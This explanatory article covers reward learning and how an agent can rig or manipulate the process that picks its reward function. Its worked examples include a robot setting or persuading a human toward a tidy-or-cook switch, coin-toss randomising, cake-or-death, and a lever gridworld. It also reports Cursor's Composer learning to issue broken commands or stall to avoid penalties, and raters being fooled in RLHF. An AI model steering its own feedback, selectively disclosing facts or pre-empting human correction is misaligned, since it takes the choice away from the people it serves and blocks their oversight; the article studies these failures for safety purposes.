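# How an Agent That Learns Its Reward Function Can Manipulate Which One It Gets

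## What it means for an agent to learn its reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that acts in some environment, improves its behaviour by pursuing a numerical score. In the textbook case, a fixed rule determines the score, such as the points in a video game. In reward learning, the agent starts with several candidate rules and doesn't know which one is correct. It finds out from a person's behaviour, an instruction or the position of a switch, and then acts on what it learned. There are good practical reasons for this approach, but it has a serious weakness because an agent that can affect the person or the switch may score better by changing which rule it learns than by finding out which one is correct.

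### The parts of the problem

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk to its owner. At each moment the arm takes an action, such as moving a few centimetres to the left, and then receives an observation of where the mug, the laptop and the owner now are. The full sequence of actions and observations is the history. A policy is the arm's rule for choosing an action after any history, and it may involve chance. One policy is to go straight for the owner's hand, and another is to swing wide of the laptop. A reward function gives a number to each history, perhaps 10 points if the mug arrives, minus one point for every second it takes. Since the arm cannot be sure what will happen, it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward over possible histories, weighted by their probability.

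In the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the environment sends the agent a reward after every action. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same definitions but leaves the reward out of what the agent receives. Its histories contain only actions and observations, and a reward function maps each complete history to a number. The agent never sees its score, so it has to infer from the history which reward function applies.

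### Why designers let agents learn the rule

Some goals are easy to write down as a reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers give a simulated walking figure points for staying upright and moving forward, and subtract a little for effort. Most of what people want around the house is harder to write down. If a designer rewards a robot arm for delivering coffee quickly and forgets about a laptop in the way, the arm swings the hot coffee over the keyboard because that is the shortest path, and it still earns the full reward. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward function in a way its designers did not intend. Armstrong and colleagues describe the usual response, in which the designer adds a clause to the rule, tests again, finds the next loophole and adds another clause.

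Learning the rule from people promises a way out, because a person who could never list everything that matters about a coffee delivery can still recognise a good one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, survey the sources of such information and treat every one of them as a choice that a person makes among options:

- In a demonstration, the owner guides the arm along one path out of all the paths she could have shown.
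- In a comparison, she sees two paths and picks one.
- With an instruction, she picks a sentence, which the robot must translate into the paths that would satisfy it.
- With an off switch, she prefers the path so far, followed by standing still, to the path the robot was about to complete.

People can also specify the task directly with a switch, such as one that sets a domestic robot to either tidy or cook. They reveal some of what they want without meaning to. For example, shoes in a neat row by the front door are evidence that somebody wants them there.

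To turn a choice into evidence, Jeon and colleagues assume that people choose well but not perfectly. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the arm has two candidate reward functions. The first makes the short path worth one point more than the detour, and the second makes the detour worth one point more. With β = 1, an owner who holds the second picks the detour with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. A robot that starts from even odds and sees her pick the detour once should therefore assign probability 0.73 to the second function. If she picks the detour again, that probability rises to 0.88.

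In practice, an agent often has too little evidence to identify a single reward function. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with a real robot arm, a mug, a table, a laptop and a person. One curved demonstration could mean that the demonstrator wants the mug kept near the person, wants it kept off the laptop, wants both, or just likes curves. The instruction "Stay away" does not specify what to stay away from. The demonstration and the instruction together often resolve the ambiguity, and the paper's method, which uses a language model to interpret them jointly, beat earlier language-based methods by up to 15% with up to 4.7 times less data. But many preferences are possible even on one desk. The paper's simulation has five features, each of which the person may want, want to avoid or not care about, which gives 242 distinct preferences. So an agent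 that learns its reward function normally keeps several candidates and assigns a probability to each.

### Learning before acting and learning while acting

Reward learning can run in two stages. First, the designers collect demonstrations or ratings and fit a reward function to them. Then they freeze that function, and the agent optimises it. The function may be wrong, and the agent may exploit its errors, but the agent cannot influence the data the function was fitted to, because the designers collected that data before the agent started optimising.

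In the other arrangement, the agent learns the reward function while pursuing it. The owner now reacts while the arm is carrying the coffee, and her reactions depend in part on what the arm does. Armstrong and colleagues observe that the agent therefore optimises her feedback as well as the coffee delivery. Suppose a frown from the owner counts as evidence for the reward function that favours the detour, and the one that favours the short path is easier to score well on. The arm can then keep the frown out of its history by waiting until she looks away. The agent can gain by changing the feedback only when learning and acting overlap.

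The two arrangements are not always clearly separate. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers that would earn high ratings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, so that the training rewards deception. With one round of ratings, this is an error in a frozen reward function. Once the developers collect a second round on the newly trained model's answers, the ratings depend on how the model has learned to influence raters.

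Some companies have shortened that loop to hours. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), most providers of language models train on static data or paid raters and release a new model every few months. The coding company Cursor instead sends new versions of its code-suggestion model to users throughout the day and trains on which suggestions they accept. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model that edits code on request, and reports a new version as often as every five hours.

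Cursor also reports two ways the model learned to avoid bad scores. At first the training data left out any case in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. In both cases the model exploited a gap in a fixed scoring rule, which Cursor then changed. These are examples of reward hacking, not of a model persuading users to want something different. Still, training taught the model to control which feedback it received.

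However, learning while acting does not by itself create the incentive to tamper. Laidlaw and colleagues developed an assistant that helps a player build a house in a game modelled on Minecraft. Only the player can see the plan, so the assistant has to work it out, from more than 10^400 possibilities, by watching what the player does. When it built a wall too high and the player knocked out one block, the assistant removed the rest of the extra row. It reduced the number of building moves a simulated player had to make from about 200 to 158. The assistant learns while it acts, but it has no reason to tamper, because the game fixes the plan before the first move and scores every block against it. Misleading the player would not change the plan and would only make it harder to work out.

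### The value that the agent maximises

To see when tampering pays, it helps to have the agent's objective in symbols. Write h for a complete history and R for a reward function. A learning process is a rule that gives, for each complete history, the probability that each candidate reward function is the correct one:

P(R | h)

The definition does not specify how the rule works internally. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, an earlier post by Armstrong, explains this generality. A method may ask the person questions, watch her behave or run some cooperative procedure, but by the end of the last turn it must have an estimate of how probable the various reward functions are. Only the map from histories to those estimates affects what the agent will do. The exponential rule for choices between paths yields one such map, and the rule "Whatever is written on the note on the fridge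 at the end of the day is correct" yields another.

Armstrong and colleagues then define the value of a policy π as

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

A policy's nominal value is the expected reward by the agent's own reckoning, using whichever reward function it ends up with. It is calculated by scoring each possible history by every reward function, then averaging those scores, weighted by how probable the learning process makes each reward function given that history. The results are then averaged over all histories, weighted by how probable each history is if the agent follows the policy. The nominal value can differ from the policy's true value, which is the expected reward by the reward function that the human would have chosen without interference.

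The inner sum, Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h), gives a single number for each history, so it is itself an ordinary reward function, a blend of the candidates. Mathematically, an agent that learns its reward function is an ordinary agent maximizing this blend. It can get a high value by bringing about a history that scores well on the reward function the evidence favours, or by bringing about a history in which the evidence favours a reward function that gives the agent a high score. The formula does not penalize the second way.

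### A coin on a rock

*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's post introducing the paper, illustrates the difficulty with a simple example. Somebody flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. In an hour, you may visit it for a few minutes. Before the visit, you assign a probability of one half to the coin showing heads an hour after you see it. After the visit, that probability is close to zero or one, depending on which side was up when you last saw the coin. This looks like a standard case of starting with a prior and updating on evidence.

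But you could also pick the coin up during the visit and put it back heads up. Your last observation is then heads, so you become nearly certain of heads, and you are right. You applied the same rule correctly, but this time you decided how the coin lay instead of finding out.

Suppose one reward function is correct if the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. The learning process assigns probability 1 to the function that matches the side the agent last saw, or one half to each if the agent never looks. The agent then has time for one job. The heads job is worth 8 under the heads function, the tails job is worth 2 under the tails function, and each is worth nothing under the other function.

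| What the agent does at the rock | Nominal value |
|---|---|
| Stays away, then does the heads job | ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4 |
| Looks, then does the job that matches | ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 |
| Sets the coin to heads, then does the heads job | 1 × 8 = 8 |

Looking at the coin scores one point more than staying away, which is the proper value of the information to an agent that will act on it. Setting the coin scores three points more than looking, for a total of 8 by the agent's own calculation. But if the original toss recorded somebody's wish, an agent that set the coin would serve that wish only half the time, so the true value would be 4, the same as staying away from the rock.

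One could object that setting a coin is not learning and that the definition should exclude it. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the word "learning" fits badly, but keeps it because people do call "ask your programmer" a way of learning, even though an agent can sometimes manipulate a programmer's answer as easily as it can set a coin.

Common sense does not sort the cases reliably either. In the post's example, an AI must find out whether humans prefer cake or death by questioning two guards, one truthful and one a liar. Asking a guard at random and taking the reply as final is genuine learning, though it seems careless and may give the wrong answer, because the reply depends on facts that were settled beforehand. The more careful plan, to find out which guard is truthful and then take that guard's word, can be manipulated. If "death" is the easier goal and the truthful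 guard looks likely to say "cake", the AI does better by never quite finishing its enquiry, or by forcing the guard to say "death" first. Armstrong and colleagues replace such intuitions with formal tests of the rule P(R | h) itself.

If an agent can affect its source of information about which reward function is correct, when does it gain by steering that source instead of consulting it? Which changes to the agent or its learning process remove that gain without also removing its reason to learn?

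## The robot with a tidy-or-cook switch

The standard example of an agent that gains by steering its source of information is a domestic robot with two possible reward functions, one for tidying the house and one for cooking. A human chooses between them with a switch. Cooking earns more reward than tidying, so the robot's best plan is to set the switch to "cook" before the human gets there or, if it can't reach the switch, to get the human to choose "cook".

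Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, told this story in a series of online posts. The fullest version is dated 16 March 2018, but the robot already appears in a post of 2 June 2017. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, which supplied the notation for the series, links to both posts. Armstrong first called such a learning process "biased" and later changed the word to "rigged" because "bias" already had too many other meanings.

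The story has no figures in it. The ones below are illustrative, and small enough to check by hand.

### A four-hour shift

Suppose the robot works for four hours. Tidying earns 1 point an hour if "tidy" is the correct reward function, cooking earns 3 points an hour if "cook" is, and the wrong job earns nothing. The human is equally likely to want either. The robot learns its reward function only from the switch. The first setting determines the reward function for the whole shift, and until then each has a probability of one half.

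An honest robot lets the human choose at the start of the shift and then does the job. Half the time it tidies for 4 points, and half the time it cooks for 12, so it expects

½ × 4 + ½ × 12 = 8

Now let the robot get to the switch first and set it to "cook". It cooks for four hours and scores 12 every time. This is its nominal value, and the sum contains no mistake, because the learning process really does give "cook" a probability of 1 once the switch is in that position. But half the time the human wanted the house tidied and has no use for four hours of cooking. The true worth of the plan, counted by what the human wanted, is

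½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 points by its own count, and the human loses 2. A robot with no switch, built only to cook, would also be worth 6 to the human, so setting the switch removes the whole benefit of learning.

The robot can do this without touching the switch. Let p be the probability that the human chooses "cook" after everything the robot has said and done. The nominal value is then 4(1 − p) + 12p, or 4 + 8p. Suppose the robot persuades half of the people who would have chosen "tidy" to choose "cook", which raises p from 0.5 to 0.75. The nominal value rises from 8 to 10, but the true worth falls from 8 to 7, because a quarter of the time the robot cooks for somebody who wanted a tidy house. Every ten percentage points of persuasion raise the nominal value by 0.8 and lower the true worth by 0.4. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* makes the general point that an agent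 which tricks or coerces a person into saying "yes" or "no" has indirectly chosen its own reward function whenever the answer determines that function.

The robot can sometimes also score more by keeping the human from choosing at all. Suppose it finds the note "House is a mess, must get it tidied today" on the fridge. If the human reaches the switch, the robot will tidy for 4 points. Fridge notes don't affect the learning process, however, so if the switch stays untouched, the probability of "cook" remains one half, and four hours of cooking have a nominal value of 6. The robot therefore scores more by hiding the switch or starting a long conversation in another room, even though the true value of its cooking that day is zero.

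### Cake or death

The untouched switch is a household version of a problem that Armstrong described before the robot example appeared. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes agents that learn their values while operating, so their current values give them a reason to interfere with the values they will have later. The paper calls this "motivated value selection." Armstrong presented it in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas.

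The main example is an agent that assigns 50% probability to each of two views of what is right: baking somebody a cake, or killing people. It can bake one cake, worth one point under the first view and nothing under the second, or cause three deaths, worth three points under the second view and nothing under the first. Before acting, it can ask which view is correct, and it will accept the answer as final.

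Armstrong first shows how a careless designer gets this wrong. Suppose the agent scores its later actions by the odds it holds now. Asking leads half the time to one cake, which it scores at ½, and half the time to three deaths, which it scores at 1½, for an average of 1. Not asking leads to three deaths and a score of 1½, so the agent doesn't ask. The error is using the old odds to score actions it will take after hearing the answer. If it scores those actions by its later beliefs, asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, and the agent asks.

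The corrected agent has a subtler problem, the same one the robot has with the note on the fridge. Suppose it has worked out from earlier evidence that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will certainly make one cake and get one point. If it doesn't ask, its odds stay even and three deaths are still worth 1½ points, so it causes them. If cake were the easy option, the same agent would be eager to ask, and would even give up some of its score to get the answer. Armstrong calls this the "sophisticated" cake-or-death problem, and the robot that sets its own switch is a case of it.

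To rule out such behaviour, Armstrong applied a fact about ordinary evidence to an agent's values. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% may expect a look at the barometer to change that figure, but she can't expect it to rise on average, or she should raise it already. Armstrong's condition, "conservation of expected ethics", requires that whatever the agent does, the average of the probability it will later give to each reward function equals the probability it gives now. A learning process is unriggable if it meets this condition and riggable if it doesn't. When the human sets the switch, the probability of "cook" goes from one half to either 0 or 1 with equal chances, so the average stays at one half. When the robot sets it, the probability goes from one half to 1, which breaks the condition.

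Armstrong and Jan Leike then studied the question in reinforcement learning in *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, a round-up of safety papers from that year's machine-learning conference, describes it as a study of the incentives of an agent that learns its reward function while maximising reward, with some ways to weaken the incentive to manipulate the learning. The domestic robot example comes from the work that followed.

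### When the human is an hour late

In another version in Armstrong's posts, the robot doesn't favour cooking, but the human still loses the choice. The human will arrive an hour into the shift, and the robot has to do something in the meantime.

The robot's best honest plan is to cook until the human arrives and then obey for three hours. In the first hour, cooking has an expected value of ½ × 3 = 1.5, while tidying has ½ × 1 = 0.5. The three hours of obeying are worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 9 = 6, for a total of 7.5. This is half a point less than the 8 it would expect with a punctual human, because it spends the first hour not knowing which task it should do.

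The robot can avoid that loss by tossing a fair coin at the start of the shift and setting the switch to match. It then has its reward function immediately and can spend all four hours on the matching job. The nominal value is ½ × 4 + ½ × 12 = 8. But the coin matches what the human wanted only half the time. The robot cooks for someone who wanted cooking with probability ¼, and tidies for someone who wanted tidying with probability ¼, so the true value is ¼ × 12 + ¼ × 4 = 4.

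| What the robot does when the human is an hour late | Nominal value | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stands idle for an hour, then obeys | 6 | 6 |
| Tidies for an hour, then obeys | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Cooks for an hour, then obeys | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Sets the switch by a coin toss | 8 | 4 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" | 12 | 6 |

An unrestricted robot would set the switch to "cook" rather than toss a coin. The coin matters only once the designers have ruled that out, for instance by forbidding any action that changes the average probability of "cook". Such a ban still allows the toss. The probability is one half beforehand, and afterward it is 0 or 1 with equal chances, just as it would be if the human had chosen. The toss therefore satisfies conservation of expected ethics, even though it settles the choice before the human arrives.

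The coin toss is also worse for the human than rigging, 4 against 6. Both robots are equally likely to do the job the human wants, but the rigging robot always does the job that is worth more when it is the right one, while the tossing robot does the less valuable job on half its shifts. A test that bans rigging but permits the coin toss can therefore leave the human worse off than no test.

*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes randomising as a kind of artificial learning that an agent uses when the real learning is slow or incomplete. This fits the robot example. If the human is t hours late, the honest robot expects 8 − 0.5t points, while a coin toss at the start is worth 8 points however late the human is. If the human never comes, the toss is worth 2 points more.

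In the same post, an agent can wait for a human's verdict or randomise its reward, with equal odds either way. Under one learning process only the human's verdict counts as evidence, and under the other the random outcome counts too. The agent and its surroundings are the same in both cases, but the agent gains from randomising only under the second process. The robot's designers meant the switch to record what the human wanted, but the rule they wrote depends on the switch's position, whoever set it.

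Averages can hide manipulation that is worse than a coin toss. If the robot crosses two wires so that each setting selects the other job, the probability of "cook" is still one half and the nominal value is still 8, but the true worth is zero. With these pay-offs the robot gains nothing by crossing the wires, but the agent in an example from Armstrong and colleagues does have a reason to make a similar swap. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The swap leaves the probability of each reward function at one half, and the agent makes it because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

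In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), the researcher Ryan Carey suggested describing the difference in terms of medical trials. A drug that cures half its patients and poisons the other half has no effect on average but a very large effect on each patient. Conservation of expected ethics constrains only the average effect of the agent's behaviour on the reward function. Protecting the human's choice requires something like no effect in each individual case, so that if the human would have chosen "tidy" on a given day, the robot ends up with "tidy".

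Armstrong had already found a gap in the average test in 2015, with a different example. The cake-or-death agent now knows that it can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it starts. If nobody tells it anything about right and wrong, it makes the easy thing and expects ½ × 3 = 1.5 points. Suppose that a reliable source, if asked, would tell it that the right thing is the hard one. It would then make one of the hard thing, for 1 point, so it avoids asking. Cake and death are symmetrical, so asking leaves the average probability that each is right at one half, which satisfies the test. Armstrong proposed a stricter condition, under which the average must stay the same both overall and given any fact the agent might learn, such as "cake is easy". He added that it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets the condition, and that it may be too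 strong to be useful.

### Both incentives on one graph

Armstrong drew a graph that shows the incentives to learn, to randomise and to rig together. The horizontal axis is q, the probability that "cook" is correct, and the vertical axis is the robot's expected reward. With the figures above, the graph for one hour of work looks like this.

Suppose first that the robot will never learn more than it knows now. An hour of tidying is worth 1 − q and an hour of cooking is worth 3q. The robot picks the job worth more, so it earns max(1 − q, 3q). The two values are equal at q = ¼, so the robot's earnings fall from 1 to 0.75 as q rises from 0 to ¼, then climb to 3 as q rises to 1. Each job's value is a straight line in q, and however many jobs there are, the highest of those lines forms a curve that bends upwards or stays straight.

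If the robot learns the answer immediately and without losing any reward, it moves from q to 1 with probability q, where it earns 3 an hour, and to 0 with probability 1 − q, where it earns 1. On average it earns (1 − q) × 1 + q × 3 = 1 + 2q an hour, which is the straight line joining the two ends of the curve.

| Probability of "cook" (q) | Without learning more: max(1 − q, 3q) | After learning the answer: 1 + 2q | Gap |
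|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ¼ | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| ¾ | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The gap between the curve and the line is the value of having the information an hour earlier. At q = ½ it is 0.5, the difference between the 8 points with a punctual human and the 7.5 with one who is an hour late. The gap is largest at q = ¼, where the robot has no reason to prefer either job, and zero at both ends, where the robot has nothing left to learn.

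That gap gives the robot an incentive to learn, as the designers intended. It also gives the robot an incentive to toss a coin instead of asking the human, because a coin that comes up "cook" with probability q leads to the same two outcomes with the same probabilities as an honest answer. Both methods give the same expected reward, so the robot will use whichever is quicker.

The robot has an incentive to rig because the right end of the line, at 3, is higher than the left end, at 1. Moving from q = ½ to the right end gains it 1 point an hour, which over four hours raises its total from 8 to 12. A robot that was already sure of "tidy" would gain 2 points an hour, or 8 over a shift, by getting the setting changed.

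Armstrong concludes that if the curve is straight, it coincides with the line above it and the robot has no incentive to learn, and that if it is also level, the robot has no incentive to rig either. Suppose a third job, washing the dishes, earns 2 points an hour under "tidy" and 4 under "cook", the most of any job under each. The robot washes dishes whatever the switch position, so it gains nothing by learning the position. It still gains by setting the switch to "cook", because the same work then earns twice as much. For the curve to be level as well, a single job would have to be the best under both reward functions and earn the same under each, and the switch would then make no difference to what the robot does or earns.

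### Why this is a failure

The designers put in a switch so that its position would be evidence of what the human wants. If the robot is honest, a visitor who sees the switch set to "cook" can be certain that the human wanted cooking. If the robot always sets the switch to "cook" itself, the visitor's probability that the human wanted cooking stays at one half. If the robot persuades half of the humans who would have chosen "tidy" to choose "cook", the probability is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. In all three cases, the robot itself assigns probability 1 to the cooking reward. By its own standard it has learned the reward function completely, even when it has found out nothing about the human.

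When the robot reaches the switch first, the human also loses a way to correct it. Armstrong and colleagues explain that designers want people in the loop because a person can correct a badly specified reward function when the agent finds an exploit in it. Suppose the "cook" function rewards the robot for each dish, and the robot fills the kitchen with boiled eggs. The human could respond by turning the switch to "tidy", but tomorrow the robot will get there first again. It gains most from doing so when the flaw in the "cook" function makes cooking most rewarding, so the human is unable to correct the flaw when correction is needed.

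The incentive to rig the switch grows as the robot improves. If the robot becomes a faster cook and earns 5 points an hour instead of 3, the honest plan is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 20 = 12 and setting the switch is worth 20, so the gain from rigging doubles from 4 to 8. Getting better at dealing with people also makes the robot more able to rig the switch. Armstrong and colleagues note that humans have biases and inconsistencies that an agent may exploit, even by accident, and that an agent learning from people could have an incentive to get better at fooling them.

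*Rigging is a form of wireheading* connects this behavior to the older problem of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the source or measurement of its reward instead of doing the task the reward stands for. Its example is a bot that guards the private part of an online forum. The designers reward the bot for letting in users who have the right to enter, and users show that right by typing the correct password. The bot therefore scores well by giving a user the password and then asking for it. The password then no longer shows that the user has the right to enter, just as a switch that the robot set to "cook" doesn't show that it should cook.

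The robot only maximises the objective its designers wrote, which gives 12 for setting the switch. This is a good reason not to blame the robot, but it doesn't make the design a success. The designers wanted the robot to do what the human wanted, and their formula uses the position of the switch to represent that.

It is less obvious where to draw the line, since people build these agents to find strategies nobody thought of. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) mentions the unexpected play of programs at Go and StarCraft. A surprising use of the switch is objectionable, unlike a surprising move at Go, because it changes which behaviour counts as good, and the robot then scores well by the changed standard. No move on a Go board can change what counts as winning. The paper also describes a game with rocks and diamonds in which the agent collects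 more reward by altering the reward rule, though the user never wanted the altered rule.

True worth depends on what the human would have chosen without interference, and a stronger form of the objection is that there may be no fact about this. The human might not have thought about dinner yet, for example. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter distinguishes narrow preferences, such as whether you are having a nice time now, from ambitious ones about how the universe should go in the long run. Narrow preferences plausibly exist before the agent does anything, so it can learn them. Ambitious ones, on this view, form only at the end of a long process of reflection, so an agent has nothing to find at the start. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that a person's values are already implicit in the algorithm their brain runs, even if nobody has spelled them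 out.

The objection is weak for tidying and cooking. A person who hasn't decided yet would still decide on reaching the switch, and the rigging robot takes that decision away whether or not it was already made. For an agent learning what somebody wants from the next thirty years, it is much harder to say what true worth is, and so how much is lost by rigging.

### What the failure needs

The robot needs only a few ordinary features to manipulate which reward function it gets. It has no hostility toward the human, no false beliefs and no dislike of tidying. Removing the features one at a time helps show what each contributes.

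The robot favours one setting only if the two hourly rewards differ. Over a four-hour shift, with even odds, the gain from rigging is twice the difference between them, which here is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. With equal rewards it is zero. Tossing the coin benefits the robot regardless of this difference, whenever the human's answer is slow to arrive and knowing it would change what the robot does.

The robot also has to be able to affect the source. It can affect the position of a switch or a person's mood ten minutes from now, but if somebody sealed a note in an envelope yesterday, it can only open the envelope, not change the note. This condition is hard to remove in practice. *Reward function learning* concludes that anything involving human feedback is generally influenceable and riggable, because the feedback depends on what the agent does.

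Finally, the robot has to plan across the update. Moving the switch earns no points in itself, so the robot moves it only because it foresees that its later cooking will be scored under the new setting and includes that score in its current plan. A robot that always did the highest-scoring job for the next minute would never touch the switch. A robot that judged all its future work by its present estimate of the reward function would also lack this reason to touch it, although Armstrong's careless cake-or-death agent, which judged that way, found a reason not to ask. All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected reward, and whether trained models do so is a separate question.

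### Locking the switch

If the problem is that the robot can reach the switch, the obvious fix is to lock the switch so that only the human can set it. The robot can then read the switch but can't choose its setting or decide it by a coin toss.

The learning process still depends on what the human does, though, and the robot is in the same house, so it can try to influence the human. The pay-offs are still 12 points if the human chooses "cook" and 4 for "tidy". A robot that could always talk the human into "cook" would score higher than an honest one as long as the conversation took less than 80 minutes of its shift. At 80 minutes, the remaining 2 hours and 40 minutes of cooking would earn the same 8 points as an honest shift, but the true worth of the manipulative robot's shift would be down to 4.

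Armstrong listed ways in which an agent that learns by asking questions could get the answers it prefers. It could choose whom to ask, and ask them when they were tired or unusually alert. It could use ambiguous words, or exploit differences between how it and they use a term. It could also ask leading questions or choose its hypothetical cases carefully. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing one person in front of the train, though the two situations are formally very similar. An agent expected to generalise from simple examples could therefore pick the ones that favour the answer it wants. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions, which is the only one of these methods that a lock on the switch would stop.

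Some of the remaining ways to influence the human's choice are hard to forbid because they look like good service. Suppose there is fish in the fridge that will spoil by tonight. A helpful robot mentions it, and the human, who was about to choose "tidy", chooses "cook". The robot could predict that mentioning the fish would make "cook" more likely, so by the formal test this is rigging, though most people would want to know about the fish. Suppose also that guests are due at six and will see the state of the living room. A robot that maximises its nominal value mentions the fish and leaves out the guests, without saying anything false. Designers who ban all influence therefore lose the warning about the fish, but if they allow honest influence, the robot will select which true facts to mention.

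The lock can still be useful, and so can learning from people. *Reward function learning* suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in return for other good qualities, and in this example that is reasonable as long as the rigging stays small. If the robot can move the human's choice from 50% to 55% and no further, its nominal value is 8.4 and its true worth is 7.8, well above the 6 points from a robot that can only cook. But the 55% limit depends on how persuasive the robot currently is, and the lock doesn't stop it from rising. In this example, persuasion that takes no working time can lower the true worth to 6 at worst, but time spent talking lowers it further, as the 80-minute conversation did. In worse cases, a rigged process can even lead an agent to a plan that is worse than an alternative under every reward function it might end up with.

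### Paying both jobs the same

The designers might instead leave the switch where it is and remove the reason to prefer "cook", by making tidying earn 3 points an hour when "tidy" is correct, the same as cooking earns under "cook". If the human chooses at the start, the honest robot scores 12 whichever job it gets. It also scores 12 if it sets the switch itself, so it gains nothing by doing that or by pressuring the human.

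Then the human is an hour late. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it has to guess which job to do for the first hour, which is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. The three hours of obedience that follow are worth 9, so the total is 10.5. If the robot sets the switch itself at the start, it scores 12. Both settings give the same score, so it may toss a coin or take whichever job is nearer. By the time the human arrives, the robot is already committed to one job, and in the new units the true worth of its work is 6.

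Equal rates have increased the robot's incentive to set the switch early. Under the old rates, setting it by coin toss gained the robot half a point for each hour the human was late, and now it gains a point and a half. At even odds the gap between the curve and the line is always half the lower of the two rates, and the designers have raised the lower rate from 1 to 3. If they instead lowered the cooking rate to 1, a robot that left the switch to a late human would get 3.5 points and one that set the switch itself would get 4, the same half-point gain as before.

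Equalizing the rates has other drawbacks. The old rates may have reflected the household's preferences, for instance that a cooked dinner is worth three times as much as an hour's tidying. Suppose the robot assigns a 40% probability to "cook" while it waits. Under the old rates it cooks, since 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 beats 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Under equal rates it tidies, and the hour is worth half as much to the household. The designers also have to know the rates in advance and keep them equal afterwards. If the robot gets quicker at cooking, or the house gets so tidy that there is little left to do, one task earns more reward than the other and the robot again has a reason to manipulate the switch. Compensatory rewards, which make up for whatever reward the agent loses when its reward function changes, try to keep the balance as circumstances change.

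Changing the rates cannot remove the robot's incentive to settle the matter early without also removing its incentive to learn. The gap at even odds is half the lower rate, so it disappears only when the lower rate is zero. If tidying earns nothing even when the human wants it, the robot cooks regardless of what it expects the human to say and has no reason to wait for the answer.

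## A cooking-and-washing robot that can pull its own levers

The robot with the tidy-or-cook switch sets the switch before it starts work. In two posts in April 2018, Armstrong described another domestic robot, which does its job first and sets its reward function afterwards. Its best plan scores lower than a simpler plan under both reward functions it might end up with. The example has only six squares, so readers can check every number by hand.

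### The grid

| | Two pizzas | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wash" lever | Start | Empty | "Cook" lever |
| | Mud splatter | | |

On each turn the robot moves one square north, south, east or west, and it can't stand still. It cooks both pizzas by entering their square, washes the mud by entering the southern square, and sets a lever by entering the lever's square. Walking into a wall ends the episode.

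Under the "cook" reward function, each pizza earns ½, so cooking both earns 1. Under "wash", cleaning up the mud earns ½. Both functions also subtract 1/20 for every turn except the one that ends the episode. Until the robot touches a lever, its learning process gives each function probability ½. After that, the function on the lever it touched most recently has probability 1.

The robot's best plan is to go north, south, east, east and east again. The first move cooks the pizzas, and the next two take it back through the start to the empty square. The fourth puts it on the "cook" lever, and the fifth runs it into the wall. Four of the five turns each carry a penalty of 1/20, so the total reward is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

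The robot can leave the lever until last because the value formula scores the whole history by the probabilities that hold at the end. The pizzas were worth ½ on average when it cooked them, and the lever makes them worth 1 in retrospect. If the robot pulled the lever first, it would have to walk back to the kitchen, which takes one more turn and lowers the total to 0.75.

| Plan | Turns that cost 1/20 | Score under "cook" | Score under "wash" | Nominal value |
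|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, stop | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook, wash, stop | 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cook, walk to the "cook" lever, stop | 4 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Pull the "cook" lever, walk back, cook, stop | 5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

If "cook" is the right reward function, the best plan scores 0.8, while cooking and stopping at once scores 0.95. If "wash" is right, the scores are −0.2 and −0.05. The best plan loses 0.15 either way because it takes three extra turns, in which the robot does no cooking or washing. *Reward function learning* describes such moves as serving only to "justify" the reward from the first move. The robot makes them because they raise the probability of "cook" from one half to 1, and so raise the nominal value from 0.45 to 0.8.

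Doing both chores without touching a lever beats the lever plan by even more, since it scores 0.85 and 0.35. If a person in the house is equally likely to want either chore, the true value of the lever plan is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (−0.2) = 0.3, half the 0.6 for doing both chores.

Armstrong and colleagues later proved that this problem extends beyond the numbers in Armstrong's example. For any riggable learning process, the candidate reward functions can be reassigned so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse on all of them than some other policy. An agent with an unriggable process never chooses such a policy.

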